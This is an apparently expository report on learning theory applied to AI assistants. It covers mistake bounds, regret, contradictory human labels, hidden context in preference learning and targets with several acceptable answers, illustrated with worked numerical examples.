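# Whether intended AI behavior is a fixed target function

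## What a target function is and what realizability assumes

In machine learning, a target function is the rule that assigns to every input the one output that counts as correct. A program that reads handwritten digits has an obvious target function, which maps each picture to the digit the writer meant. Researchers in learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples or mistakes a learner needs, often start by assuming that such a rule exists. They then ask whether a given kind of program can represent the rule, and how quickly the program can find it.

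Developers apply the same methods to AI assistants, where the supposition is less obvious. The correct output is whatever behavior people intend, and people may disagree about it, accept several answers as equally good, change their minds, or lack the expertise to judge. Whether a fixed target exists matters in practice because developers often improve an assistant by correcting one bad response after another. Some theorems guarantee that the corrections will eventually end, but they apply only if a fixed target exists and a few other conditions hold.

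### Requests, labels and rules

Take an assistant with a single decision to make: it either answers a request or declines it. The request is the input, which learning theorists also call an instance. The correct response, "answer" or "decline", is the label. The loss is a number for how bad a response is, and the simplest version, the 0-1 loss, is 1 when the response differs from the label and 0 when it matches. (A developer who thinks a harmful answer worse than a needless refusal would want a loss with more than two values. The results below use the 0-1 loss.)

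In each round of learning, an assistant receives a request, responds, is told the correct response (the label), and adjusts before the next request. Nick Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) describes this setup and assumes that a single function, called the target function, gives the correct response to every request in every round. The label therefore depends only on the request, so the same request gets the same label no matter who judges it or in which round it arrives.

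The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner chooses from. For example, suppose a filter checks each request for ten warning signs, such as the name of a weapon or somebody's home address, and the assistant sees only which signs are present. Each rule lists some of the ten signs, and an assistant following it declines any request that shows at least one sign on the list. Each sign is either on the list or off it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, including one that never leads to declining and one that leads to declining whenever any sign is present. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses rules of this form, which logicians call disjunctions, as an example of a simple class.

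### Existence, membership and reachability

"The model can't learn this" may mean that no correct function exists, that one exists but the hypothesis class does not contain it, or that the class contains it but training does not find it. This report calls these the questions of existence, membership and reachability.

A problem is realizable when some function in the hypothesis class agrees with every correct label. Diochnos calls learning realizable when the hypothesis space (the functions the learner has available) contains the whole concept class (the functions that could be the truth). He also describes a weaker version, which fixes one true function and one distribution of inputs and requires only that some hypothesis have zero error on that distribution. Such a hypothesis can differ from the truth on inputs that never come up. For example, a rule for an assistant could match the intended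 behavior on every request that users currently send but differ from it on requests that nobody has thought of yet.

Both versions assume that a true function exists. If none does, asking whether the class contains it is a badly formed question, and answering "no" is misleading because it suggests that a larger class would help. Suppose two judges give opposite labels to the same request, and both labels count. No function of the request agrees with both, so even a class containing every possible function would do no better than the 1,024 rules. (Extra context may or may not remove such a contradiction.) A developer who thinks the class is missing the true function, when no such function exists, will train a bigger model and receive the same complaints. Reachability also depends on a true function existing, since training cannot find one that doesn't, though it may still find the least bad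 function.

Even when a class of rules contains the target, a learner restricted to that class may never settle on it. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) gives an example that carries over easily to the assistant. Suppose all possible requests are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the right policy declines exactly one of them. The class of all rules of the form "decline only request n" contains the target. But a learner that must always hold some rule from this class can go wrong on every round, because an opponent can present whichever request the learner currently declines and say the correct response was to answer. If the learner may also use the rule "answer everything", which is outside the class and is itself incorrect, it errs at most once. It answers until it hits the one forbidden request,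 and from then on it knows the target.

In other cases, an opponent can force any learner to keep making mistakes forever, even though the target is in the class. The lecture notes *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) give the example of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. If the number is a risk score, the target could be a policy that declines requests at or above a fixed cutoff. The opponent always presents the midpoint between the highest score labeled "answer" and the lowest score labeled "decline", then calls the learner's response wrong. Some cutoff is always consistent with the labels given so far, so the opponent can continue indefinitely. The example requires both an opponent and scores of unlimited precision. If requests arrive at random from a fixed distribution, cutoffs are easy to learn. If only 1,024 cutoffs are possible, a learner need make at most ten mistakes,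 for a reason that applies to every finite class.

### The halving bound

The reason is the halving algorithm, which Littlestone traces to 1972. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that agree with every label so far. When a request arrives, it follows the majority of the rules on the list. When the label arrives, it removes every rule that gave the wrong response.

The proof starts with a list of |H| rules. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong and are removed, so at most |H|/2ᴹ rules remain after M mistakes. The target is never wrong, so it stays on the list, and at least one rule always remains. Hence 1 ≤ |H|/2ᴹ, which means M ≤ log₂|H|.

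For the 1,024 warning-sign rules, this gives at most ten mistakes, provided one of the rules is right. This is a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of errors however many requests the learner handles. The limit is much higher without the majority vote. Sutherland and Hu compare the majority vote with a learner that follows any one rule still on the list. Each mistake is then certain to remove only that rule, so the guarantee is |H| − 1, or 1,023 mistakes.

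If the target is in a finite class, correction eventually ends, because each correction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities and no later correction can bring them back. Littlestone notes that the same bound holds if the learner revises its list only after mistakes, so it applies to a developer who hears only complaints, as long as every bad response produces one. He also connects mistake bounds with learning from equivalence queries, which Dana Angluin had introduced the year before. There the learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either accepts it or supplies an input on which it fails, much as a developer releases a model and waits for the first bug report.

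The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone says, one instance could repeat any number of times at the beginning, with the hard ones coming only afterwards. Krishnamurthy (2017) gives his students the same warning in *Online Learning*, that the total is finite but mistakes are not guaranteed to stop by any particular round. A developer who has seen nine mistakes and then none for a year therefore has no proof that the assistant has reached the target.

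If the halving algorithm exceeds its bound of ten mistakes with 1,024 rules, and all the labels were accurate, then none of the rules was the target. Nobody can tell from the mistakes alone whether the target lies outside the class or does not exist.

### Littlestone dimension

The number of rules in a class is a crude measure of how hard it is to learn. Ten warning signs can form 1,024 possible patterns. A different class contains, for each pattern, the rule that declines that pattern and answers everything else. This class also has 1,024 members, but Littlestone points out that halving makes at most one mistake on it. The majority vote is to answer, and the first time this is wrong, the mistake identifies the target.

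The Littlestone dimension measures both classes correctly. Suppose an opponent picks a request, waits for the learner's response, and declares it wrong, but must always leave at least one rule in the class that agrees with all the labels so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes in a row that the opponent can force, whatever the learner does. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of requests, with one branch at each request for "answer" and one for "decline", such that every path from top to bottom matches some rule in the class.

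Littlestone proved that no learner that does not randomize can guarantee fewer mistakes than this number, and that a variant of halving, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, guarantees no more. Like halving, it splits the remaining rules by their response, but it chooses the side with the larger Littlestone dimension instead of the side with more rules.

The warning-sign rules have dimension ten. The opponent sends ten requests, each with a different single sign. Whether the target declines on one sign doesn't affect whether it declines on the others, so the opponent can call all ten responses wrong without contradiction. The halving bound therefore cannot be improved for this class. The numbered requests above form an infinite class with dimension one. Cutoffs on a continuous score have infinite dimension, which is why no learner could stop the mistakes there.

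### Regret, when no rule is right

All of this depends on the target being in the class. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) extended the theory to the case where no rule in the class matches every label. No finite mistake bound exists in that case, because an opponent who doesn't have to label consistently can force errors forever. The theory therefore uses a measure other than the total number of mistakes.

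In agnostic learning, realizability is not assumed, and the learner is compared with the best function in the class. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some comparator. In static regret, the comparator is the fixed rule in the class that, in hindsight, made the fewest errors over the whole run. Other versions allow the comparator to change along the way. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the learner's average error rate approaches that of the best rule or falls below it.

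Even this is impossible for a learner whose responses the opponent can foresee. With just two rules, "always answer" and "always decline", the opponent can call every response wrong, so the learner makes T errors. One of the two rules agrees with at least half of the labels, so it makes at most T/2 errors, and the regret is at least T/2. Krishnamurthy gives this argument, and Ben-David and colleagues credit the underlying observation to Thomas Cover in 1965. To avoid this lower bound, the learner must randomize, and the opponent must choose the label before seeing the response.

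For a finite class the algorithm is a softer version of halving. Every rule starts with weight 1. The learner declines with a probability equal to the share of the total weight that belongs to rules that would decline. When the label arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each mistaken rule by e^(−η), where η is a small number fixed in advance. With N rules and T rounds, η = √(8 ln N / T) gives

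expected regret ≤ √(½ · T · ln N).

For 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a rule loses about 7% of its weight for each error. Halving would remove the rule after a single error, but without realizability, one error no longer proves that a rule is the wrong one. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 6.93, so the expected regret is at most √34,657, or about 186. If the best rule errs on 5% of rounds, it makes 500 errors, and the learner makes at most about 686 in expectation. Ben-David and colleagues also state a version for a learner that knows in advance how many errors the best rule will make, which lowers the bound in this example to about 590.

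Over a million rounds, the regret bound rises to about 1,862, while the best rule, if it still errs 5% of the time, makes 50,000 errors. The allowed excess falls from 1.9% of rounds to 0.19%, which is a good result by the standards of agnostic learning. But the bound on the learner's error rate approaches 5%, not zero, so errors continue indefinitely, whereas under realizability the learner makes at most ten.

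For classes in general, including infinite ones, the best achievable regret again depends on the Littlestone dimension d. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it lies between the order of √(dT) and the order of √(dT log T). In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed the logarithmic factor, showing that the best achievable regret is √(dT) up to a constant. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) refined this to the order of √(kd) + d, where k is the number of errors the best rule makes. Realizability is the case where k is zero and the bound reduces to the finite mistake bound of order d, and the guarantee weakens gradually as k grows.

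A learner can have low regret and still be wrong much of the time. The proof of the lower bound in Ben-David and colleagues gives an example. Applied to the ten warning signs, it uses ten requests, each repeated 1,000 times, with every label decided by a fair coin flip. Any learner will make 5,000 errors on average over the 10,000 rounds. The best rule in hindsight, which picks the more frequent label for each request, makes at least 112 fewer on average, purely by luck. The weighted algorithm's regret stays below 186, as guaranteed, but the assistant is wrong half the time. There is no target function here because the same request repeatedly receives both labels, and we could not tell this from the regret alone.

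Unreliable labels do not always lead to this many errors. Ben-David and colleagues treat an intermediate case in which the class contains a target, but each label is wrong with some probability γ below one half, independently of the others. The learner's expected number of errors, counted against the true labels, is then at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))), however long the run. With 1,024 rules and γ = 0.25, that is about 52 errors. A teacher with that error rate would give about 2,500 wrong labels over 10,000 rounds, so the learner ends up far more accurate than its teacher.

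This affects how to interpret disagreement among human judges. If their labels vary randomly around a correct answer, corrections still move toward that answer, and the number of true errors is finite. If there is no correct answer, the figure of 52 is meaningless because it counts departures from a function that does not exist. The conflicting labels can look the same in both cases.

### What agnostic learning still needs

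Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the target lies in the class. It also allows for some cases in which no target function exists. Diochnos notes that in the agnostic setting the ground truth may be random and give different labels to the same instance. This may not cover every way in which intended behavior could fail to be a target function.

The protocol still needs a label and a loss for every round. In Krishnamurthy's description, the learner makes a prediction, sees the true label, and receives a loss. Regret is the difference between two sums of these losses, each with one term per round. If nobody can say whether the assistant should have answered on round 4,000, or if there is no fact of the matter, both sums are missing a term and the regret of the run is undefined. A developer can fill the gap by convention, for instance by taking the first judge's opinion as the label.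 The theorem then applies again, but it bounds error relative to the first judge's opinions, and another argument is needed to show that those opinions are the intended behavior.

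## Contradictory corrections and whether added context removes them

Suppose the developer keeps both judges' labels instead of only the first judge's, and the judges disagree about one request. The halving algorithm removes every rule that a label contradicts, so these two labels leave it with no rules.

Suppose a request shows two warning signs, the name of a chemical and a large quantity. Of the 1,024 warning-sign rules, 768 decline the request because their lists contain at least one of the two signs, and 256 answer it. The first judge labels it "decline", so the algorithm removes the 256 rules that answer. A week later, the second judge labels the same request "answer". All 768 remaining rules decline it, so the algorithm removes them too and has no majority left to follow. Learning theorists call the set of remaining rules the version space and say it collapses when it becomes empty.

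The variant that revises its list only after mistakes runs out of rules one label later. Most of the rules already predict "decline", so the first "decline" label leaves the list unchanged. The label "answer" then removes 768 rules, and a second "decline" removes the remaining 256.

The same thing happens with any class, because no function of the request agrees with both labels. One contradictory pair among 10,000 labels is enough to cause this, even if all the other labels are accurate.

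### What an empty list leaves open

The list of rules that fit the judgments can also become empty without any request repeating. Suppose the judges say "answer" to a request that shows only the chemical, "answer" to one that shows only the large quantity, and "decline" to one that shows both. No warning-sign rule fits all three judgments, because a rule that declines the third request must treat the chemical or the large quantity as a warning sign, and so it also declines at least one of the first two.

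The contradiction has at least four possible explanations. The class of rules may be too small, because the right policy could be to decline only the combination, which no rule of this form can express. A larger class would fix this. A judge may have made a mistake on one of the three labels, in which case averaging over more labels helps. The standard may have become stricter before the third label, and then old labels should be discarded. Or the judges may have no standard, and would label the same requests differently tomorrow. Somebody then has to decide what the assistant should do, because there is no standard to learn from the data.

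A larger class of functions won't help when the same request receives both labels. But two requests count as the same here if they show the same ten signs, even if their wording differs. The difference between them may therefore lie in text that the assistant never sees.

Collecting more labels doesn't show why they conflict if the labels are anonymous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for pairwise comparisons, where a person must pick the better of two responses. Suppose half of a large group picks each response. Everyone may be unsure and choose differently from one day to the next, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and people may choose at random because the form doesn't let them skip the question. The labels have the same distribution in all three cases, so any test that uses only these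 labels to decide between two of the cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Developers could separate these cases by changing how they collect labels in two ways. First, they could ask the same person twice. If people are split into two firm camps of equal size, two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, while one person never disagrees with herself. If everyone is unsure, both rates are 50%. Second, developers could let people abstain, which would separate those who have no preference from those who are unsure.

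The proven guarantees for this require many labels. With the thresholds that Saravanan and colleagues use in their simulations, 95% confidence about a single question takes about 36,000 anonymous labels and 9,000 repeated pairs. They report that 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 repeats per question were enough to recover the right diagnosis reliably in the simulations, but the data were synthetic. The method also assumes that a person's view stays the same between the two answers and that she doesn't remember the first one. If her standard changes in between, she will look unsure. And if the repeats do show two firm camps, one camp may be mistaken, each may be right about its own circumstances, or there may be no right answer.

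Many developers will want to assume that the labels are merely noisy, because this makes learning much easier. Diochnos explains that if every label is wrong with the same probability below one half, noise doesn't change how the rules rank by expected error, so the learner can look for the rule that disagrees least with the labels. Such algorithms often need an upper limit on the noise rate, which he shows how to estimate from data. However, the estimate is based on the assumption that some rule in the learner's class fits the clean labels, which is one of the things the developer wanted to find out.

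### Making context part of the input

The standard reply to contradictory corrections is that the two requests differed in context. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse using a hospital's software or from an anonymous teenager. On this view, the correct response is a function of the request and its context, meaning who asks, why, and under which rules. Opposite labels then don't contradict each other, because they belong to different inputs.

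How much this helps is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of prompts, each is perfectly consistent, and a coin toss decides which of them grades each response. On the 80% of prompts where they agree, a rule that sees only the prompt can always be right. On the rest, the label is "answer" half the time and "decline" half the time, so the assistant is wrong with probability one half whatever it does. The expected error is therefore at least

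0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ½ = 10%.

If the assistant doesn't see which judge will grade its response, no rule, fixed or randomized, can get below 10% error, even with unlimited computing power. If it does see which judge will grade the response, it can reach zero error by giving each judge the response she considers correct. The 10%, which statisticians would call irreducible error, is irreducible only for an assistant that lacks this information.

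More data cannot reduce this error either. A proof in Hanneke and Moran's *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses an even simpler case, in which a single input receives one label with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Every function errs at least a third of the time on this input. Their results imply that the learner's chance of picking the rarer label shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so training soon reaches an error rate close to one third and stays there.

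The average error can be low even when one person sees many errors. If the first judge grades 90% of the responses, an assistant that always sides with her has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. But of the responses the second judge grades, she still marks 20% wrong.

Even with the judge's identity as an input, the questions of membership and reachability remain. The judge's identity also exists only during training. When a member of the public uses the assistant, no judge grades the response, so the assistant cannot follow the instruction "do what this judge wants". The user's purpose and employer still exist at that point, though the assistant may know them only from what the user says.

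### What each added context costs

Suppose there are k contexts and any rule in the class H could be the right one in each. A complete policy picks one rule per context, so there are |H|ᵏ policies, and the halving bound becomes

log₂(|H|ᵏ) = k · log₂|H|.

With 50 contexts and 1,024 rules, the bound is 500 mistakes instead of ten. The learner can achieve this by keeping a separate list for each context. It cannot guarantee fewer, because an opponent can force ten mistakes in one context and then move to the next, where nothing the learner has learned applies. In terms of trees, the opponent attaches a tree for the second context below every endpoint of the tree for the first, so their depths add. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) uses the same construction to combine two classes.

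Adding contexts also makes learning harder when examples come at random instead of from an opponent. The relevant measure is then the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Krishnamurthy notes that it never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) proves that VC dimensions also add up when a policy combines one function from each of several classes. The warning-sign rules have VC dimension 10, so a policy with 50 separate contexts has VC dimension 500.

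A learner that is unsure which of 50 standards applies makes far fewer mistakes if a single one applies throughout. If each standard allows 1,024 rules, the learner starts with at most 51,200 candidates, and the halving algorithm makes at most 15 mistakes. For some classes, this bound is the best possible. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) shows that a union of k classes of Littlestone dimension d can have dimension at least d + log₂ k, with the logarithm rounded down, which is 15 for d = 10 and k = 50.

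Most of the 500 mistakes in the bound come from treating the contexts as unrelated. Hospitals and schools probably share most of their rules about what an assistant may say. Suppose every context uses the same basic list of warning signs, with at most one sign added or removed. Each context then has 11 possible lists, so the class has at most 1,024 × 11⁵⁰ policies and the bound falls to 182 mistakes. But if one hospital's list differs from the basic list by two signs, the class no longer contains the target and the bound no longer applies.

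The number of contexts also has to be finite. If every new user is a separate context, the learner may make ten mistakes per user, and the total grows as long as new users arrive.

### When the round number counts as context

If the context can include anything, even the round number, then some target function fits any record of corrections, however contradictory, and claiming that one exists rules nothing out. We can define f(request, t) as the label that the judge gave in round t. This function agrees with every label, even if the judge labeled the same request differently in different rounds.

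Adding the round number to the input also leaves the learner with no mistake bound if the class contains every function of request and round number. In every round, the opponent can present the same request and call the response wrong, because some function in the class always agrees with all the labels so far. The tree of requests therefore has no deepest level, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* assumes that the opponent never presents the same input twice, since a learner that remembers past labels would get the repeat right. Memory doesn't help here, because an input that includes the round number never repeats.

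Replacing the opponent with random examples from a fixed distribution helps only a little. Hanneke and Moran show that for a class that can produce every labeling of some infinite set of inputs, a learner can still eventually approach the best possible error rate. But for any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a distribution on which the learner converges more slowly.

The round number can still be a legitimate input if the class limits how the rules use it. For example, the class could contain only policies that follow one warning-sign rule up to some round and another afterwards. Over 10,000 rounds there are at most 1,024² × 10,000 such policies, so the halving algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes.

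The same problem arises with any context chosen after seeing the labels. Two contradictory cases will always differ in something, such as the time of day or a typo, and a developer can always say that this difference was the relevant one. The context variables and the class therefore have to be fixed before the labels come in. The substantive question about intended behavior is whether a class of limited complexity, fixed in advance, contains the target. With 50 contexts, 1,024 possible rules for each and accurate labels, the halving algorithm makes at most 500 mistakes if the class contains the target, so a 501st would rule that out. No number of mistakes could rule it out if the rules could use the round number without restriction.

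The full context, including the state of the judge's brain, may determine every label, so that a target function exists whether or not anyone can learn it. But this function is not what a developer means by intended behavior, because it describes whatever the judge will say, and her labels would count as correct even when she is tired or clicks the wrong button.

### Hidden context in preference learning

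Many developers train assistants on data that leaves out relevant context. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the identity of the person comparing the responses, the instructions they were following, and random lapses of attention.

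Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response a beats response b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the comparisons come from several contexts with different preferences, r ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

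Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over the comparison responses y′,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry themselves. What was new in 2023 was the application to hidden context.

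The result can be a ranking that no judge holds. Suppose judges rank three possible responses to a chemistry question. The 60% who work in laboratories rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and a refusal last. The other 40% work in schools and prefer the partial answer, then the refusal, then the full answer.

| Response | Wins against full answer | Wins against partial answer | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
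|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Partial answer | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks the partial answer first, the full answer second and the refusal third, which is neither group's order. The full answer comes second even though it would win a direct vote against either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this as a known weakness of Borda count. Removing the refusal would put the full answer first, by 60% to 40%, even though every judge thinks the refusal is worse than the partial answer. If the reward model were given each judge's workplace, it could rank the full answer first for laboratories and the partial answer first for schools.

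Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding paraphrases of the same answer, which language models often generate, to the comparisons can change the scores of all the responses. The reward model then learns a function that depends partly on which responses happened to be sampled, which is unrelated to anyone's intentions.

The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of users have low incomes, and that mentioning the grant benefits each of them by 10 units and makes everyone else 1 unit worse off. The average benefit of mentioning it is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor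 leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

If hidden context adds the same sort of independent random variation to every response, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are.

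Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. The distribution is wide where the comparisons suggest that hidden context matters. One version uses a normal distribution and another a set of discrete score levels. The r² calculated from these distributions is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses, and the remainder is an estimate of the effect of hidden context.

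The researchers tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had compared half of the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the reward model wasn't told which criterion applied to each pair. In the version that uses a normal distribution, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. In the version that uses a discrete distribution, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but the first gave 0.53 for the combined data and the second gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a developer would need a comparison dataset without hidden context to interpret the number.

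They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one in reply to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful responses. They then measured how often each model agreed with the judges about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
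| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional, normal, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, discrete | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, discrete, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distributions alone made the reward model slightly worse than the standard one. The improvement came from the risk-averse versions, which rate each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. This is a reasonable policy for a developer worried about harm, but it is the developer's choice, and the comparisons provide no reason to prefer it to taking the average. The figures also describe only reward models. The researchers expected assistants trained with them to behave accordingly, but did not show this here.

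### Recovering context that nobody recorded

Later work extended the Borda result to other training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if the developer drops the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

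Hidden context can also cause errors when the model is limited in how it can score responses. If all judges prefer one response to another, a model that can give each response any score will score the preferred one higher. Halpern and colleagues report that this can fail when the score has to be a linear function of fixed features of the response. The model then has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, and fitting the disputed ones better may mean getting a unanimous one wrong. A developer who sees such errors might reasonably suspect the labels on the unanimous comparisons, although those labels are fine.

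Other researchers have asked what extra information would be enough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical estimation methods cannot consistently measure how much people's preferences vary unless the data shows which labels came from the same person. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough, even on different prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results in which two comparisons per judge identify the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. In its psychological model, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times contain some of the information about strength that the choice alone leaves out. The method recovers the average preference even from anonymous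 judges, provided that people decide as the model assumes.

Another group of methods tries to reconstruct the context and give it to the reward model. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can work out a new person's preferences from a few example comparisons. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes a fixed number of hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and lets the mix of groups depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people would allocate humanitarian aid, chooses among a small number of preference profiles based on observed background variables. The researchers validated it on a synthetic population whose preferences they had specified, so the validation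 cannot show that real people's disagreements have this structure.

These methods reduce the number of comparisons that added context requires by assuming that people's preferences have a lot in common. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on an approach in which all judges share K basic scoring functions and each judge has her own K weights for combining them. Learning about a new judge then means estimating K numbers instead of a whole function, which takes very few comparisons. The possible combinations form a class of limited complexity, fixed in advance, that may not contain the target. If a judge's preferences are not a combination of the K functions, more comparisons will improve her weights but never get her preferences right.

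Some contradictions remain even when the assistant knows the whole context. When a man asks for his neighbor's home address, he wants an answer and the neighbor wants the assistant to decline. Even if the developer adds both people's identities and wishes to the input, the two would still label that same input differently, so somebody has to decide whose label counts.

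## Targets with several acceptable answers, or with none defined

Two people who write different responses to the same request don't necessarily disagree. If a user asks for a wedding toast, thousands of toasts would do, and each writer might accept the other's. But if a developer treats both toasts as labels for a single target function, the halving algorithm eliminates every rule on its list, as it would after a real contradiction.

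A set-valued target avoids this. It assigns to each request x a set h*(x) of acceptable responses. The assistant still gives one response, g(x), and it makes an error when that response is outside the set, so its error rate is

Pr[g(x) ∉ h*(x)].

If every set contains exactly one response, this is the ordinary error rate. With a set-valued target, every response in the set is correct, which fits written rules that allow several responses. A set of conflicting labels can also mean that only one label is correct and nobody knows which. Learning theorists call that case partial-label learning, and it still assumes a single target.

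### Three kinds of feedback

How easily an assistant can learn such a target depends on how much of each set of acceptable responses people reveal. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback. With full-set feedback, the learner sees every acceptable response to each training request. With bandit feedback, it proposes a response and finds out only whether that response is acceptable, as when a user clicks thumbs up or a program checks a proof. With demonstrations, it sees one acceptable response, which the demonstrator may choose in any way.

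The comparison uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, in which requests arrive at random from a fixed distribution. A class is learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of examples lets the learner reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever member of the class is the target. Most of the results assume that each request has at most ℓ acceptable responses.

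An assistant doesn't need to learn the whole set of acceptable answers to a request. Suppose a partial answer is always acceptable, and so is exactly one of a full answer or a refusal, with no pattern to which. Nobody can learn these sets, because earlier requests don't help predict which of the two is acceptable for a new one. But an assistant can still answer every request acceptably by always giving the partial answer.

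A useful measure of difficulty should therefore count only choices between sets that have no response in common. Suppose each request in a group has a family of possible sets with no response common to all of them, and every combination of one set per request matches some member of the class. The generalized Natarajan dimension, d, is the size of the largest such group. In the example, d is zero because all the sets contain the partial answer. If there are only two responses and every set contains one of them, d is the VC dimension.

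Hanneke and colleagues proved that if the number of possible responses, k, is finite, a class is learnable from full sets exactly when d is finite, and the same is true for bandit feedback. Learning from full sets takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and their bound for bandit feedback is larger by a factor of about k.

### Why demonstrations can fail

Demonstrations require a stronger condition. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with three responses, which we can take to be a partial answer (1), a full answer (2) and a refusal (3). The class contains two kinds of standard, where a standard is a possible set-valued target. Under a flexible standard, a partial answer is always acceptable, and so is one of the other two responses, depending on the request. Under the all-or-nothing standard, a full answer and a refusal are always acceptable and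 a partial answer never is. In symbols, with b(x) equal to 0 or 1,

flexible: h_b(x) = {1, 2 + b(x)}; all-or-nothing: g(x) = {2, 3}.

The class contains g and a flexible standard for every possible function b.

The assistant can learn this class from one full set of acceptable answers, because the set either includes the partial answer or doesn't. It can also learn the class from one bandit question, "is a partial answer acceptable here?" It then makes no errors, because it always gives partial answers if the standard is flexible and full answers otherwise.

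Now suppose the learner sees only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never writes partial answers. She writes response 2 + b(x), which is acceptable under both h_b and g, so her demonstrations are the same whichever standard is true. Suppose also that the all-or-nothing standard is true with probability 1/3 and a flexible one with probability 2/3, and that a coin flip decides b(x) for each request. On a request outside the training data, a partial answer is wrong with probability 1/3. A full answer is wrong if the standard is flexible and b(x) = 1, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and a refusal is wrong with the same probability. If there are a million equally likely requests and the developer collects 10,000 demonstrations, the demonstrations leave out about 99% of the requests, so the assistant's expected error is at least 33%.

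The failure depends on the demonstrator's habits. Suppose the developer knew that the demonstrator wrote a partial answer at least 10% of the time whenever one was acceptable. Under a flexible standard, the chance of seeing no partial answers in 100 demonstrations would then be at most about 1 in 38,000, so seeing none would be very strong evidence against a flexible standard. Without such knowledge, the absence of partial answers is uninformative.

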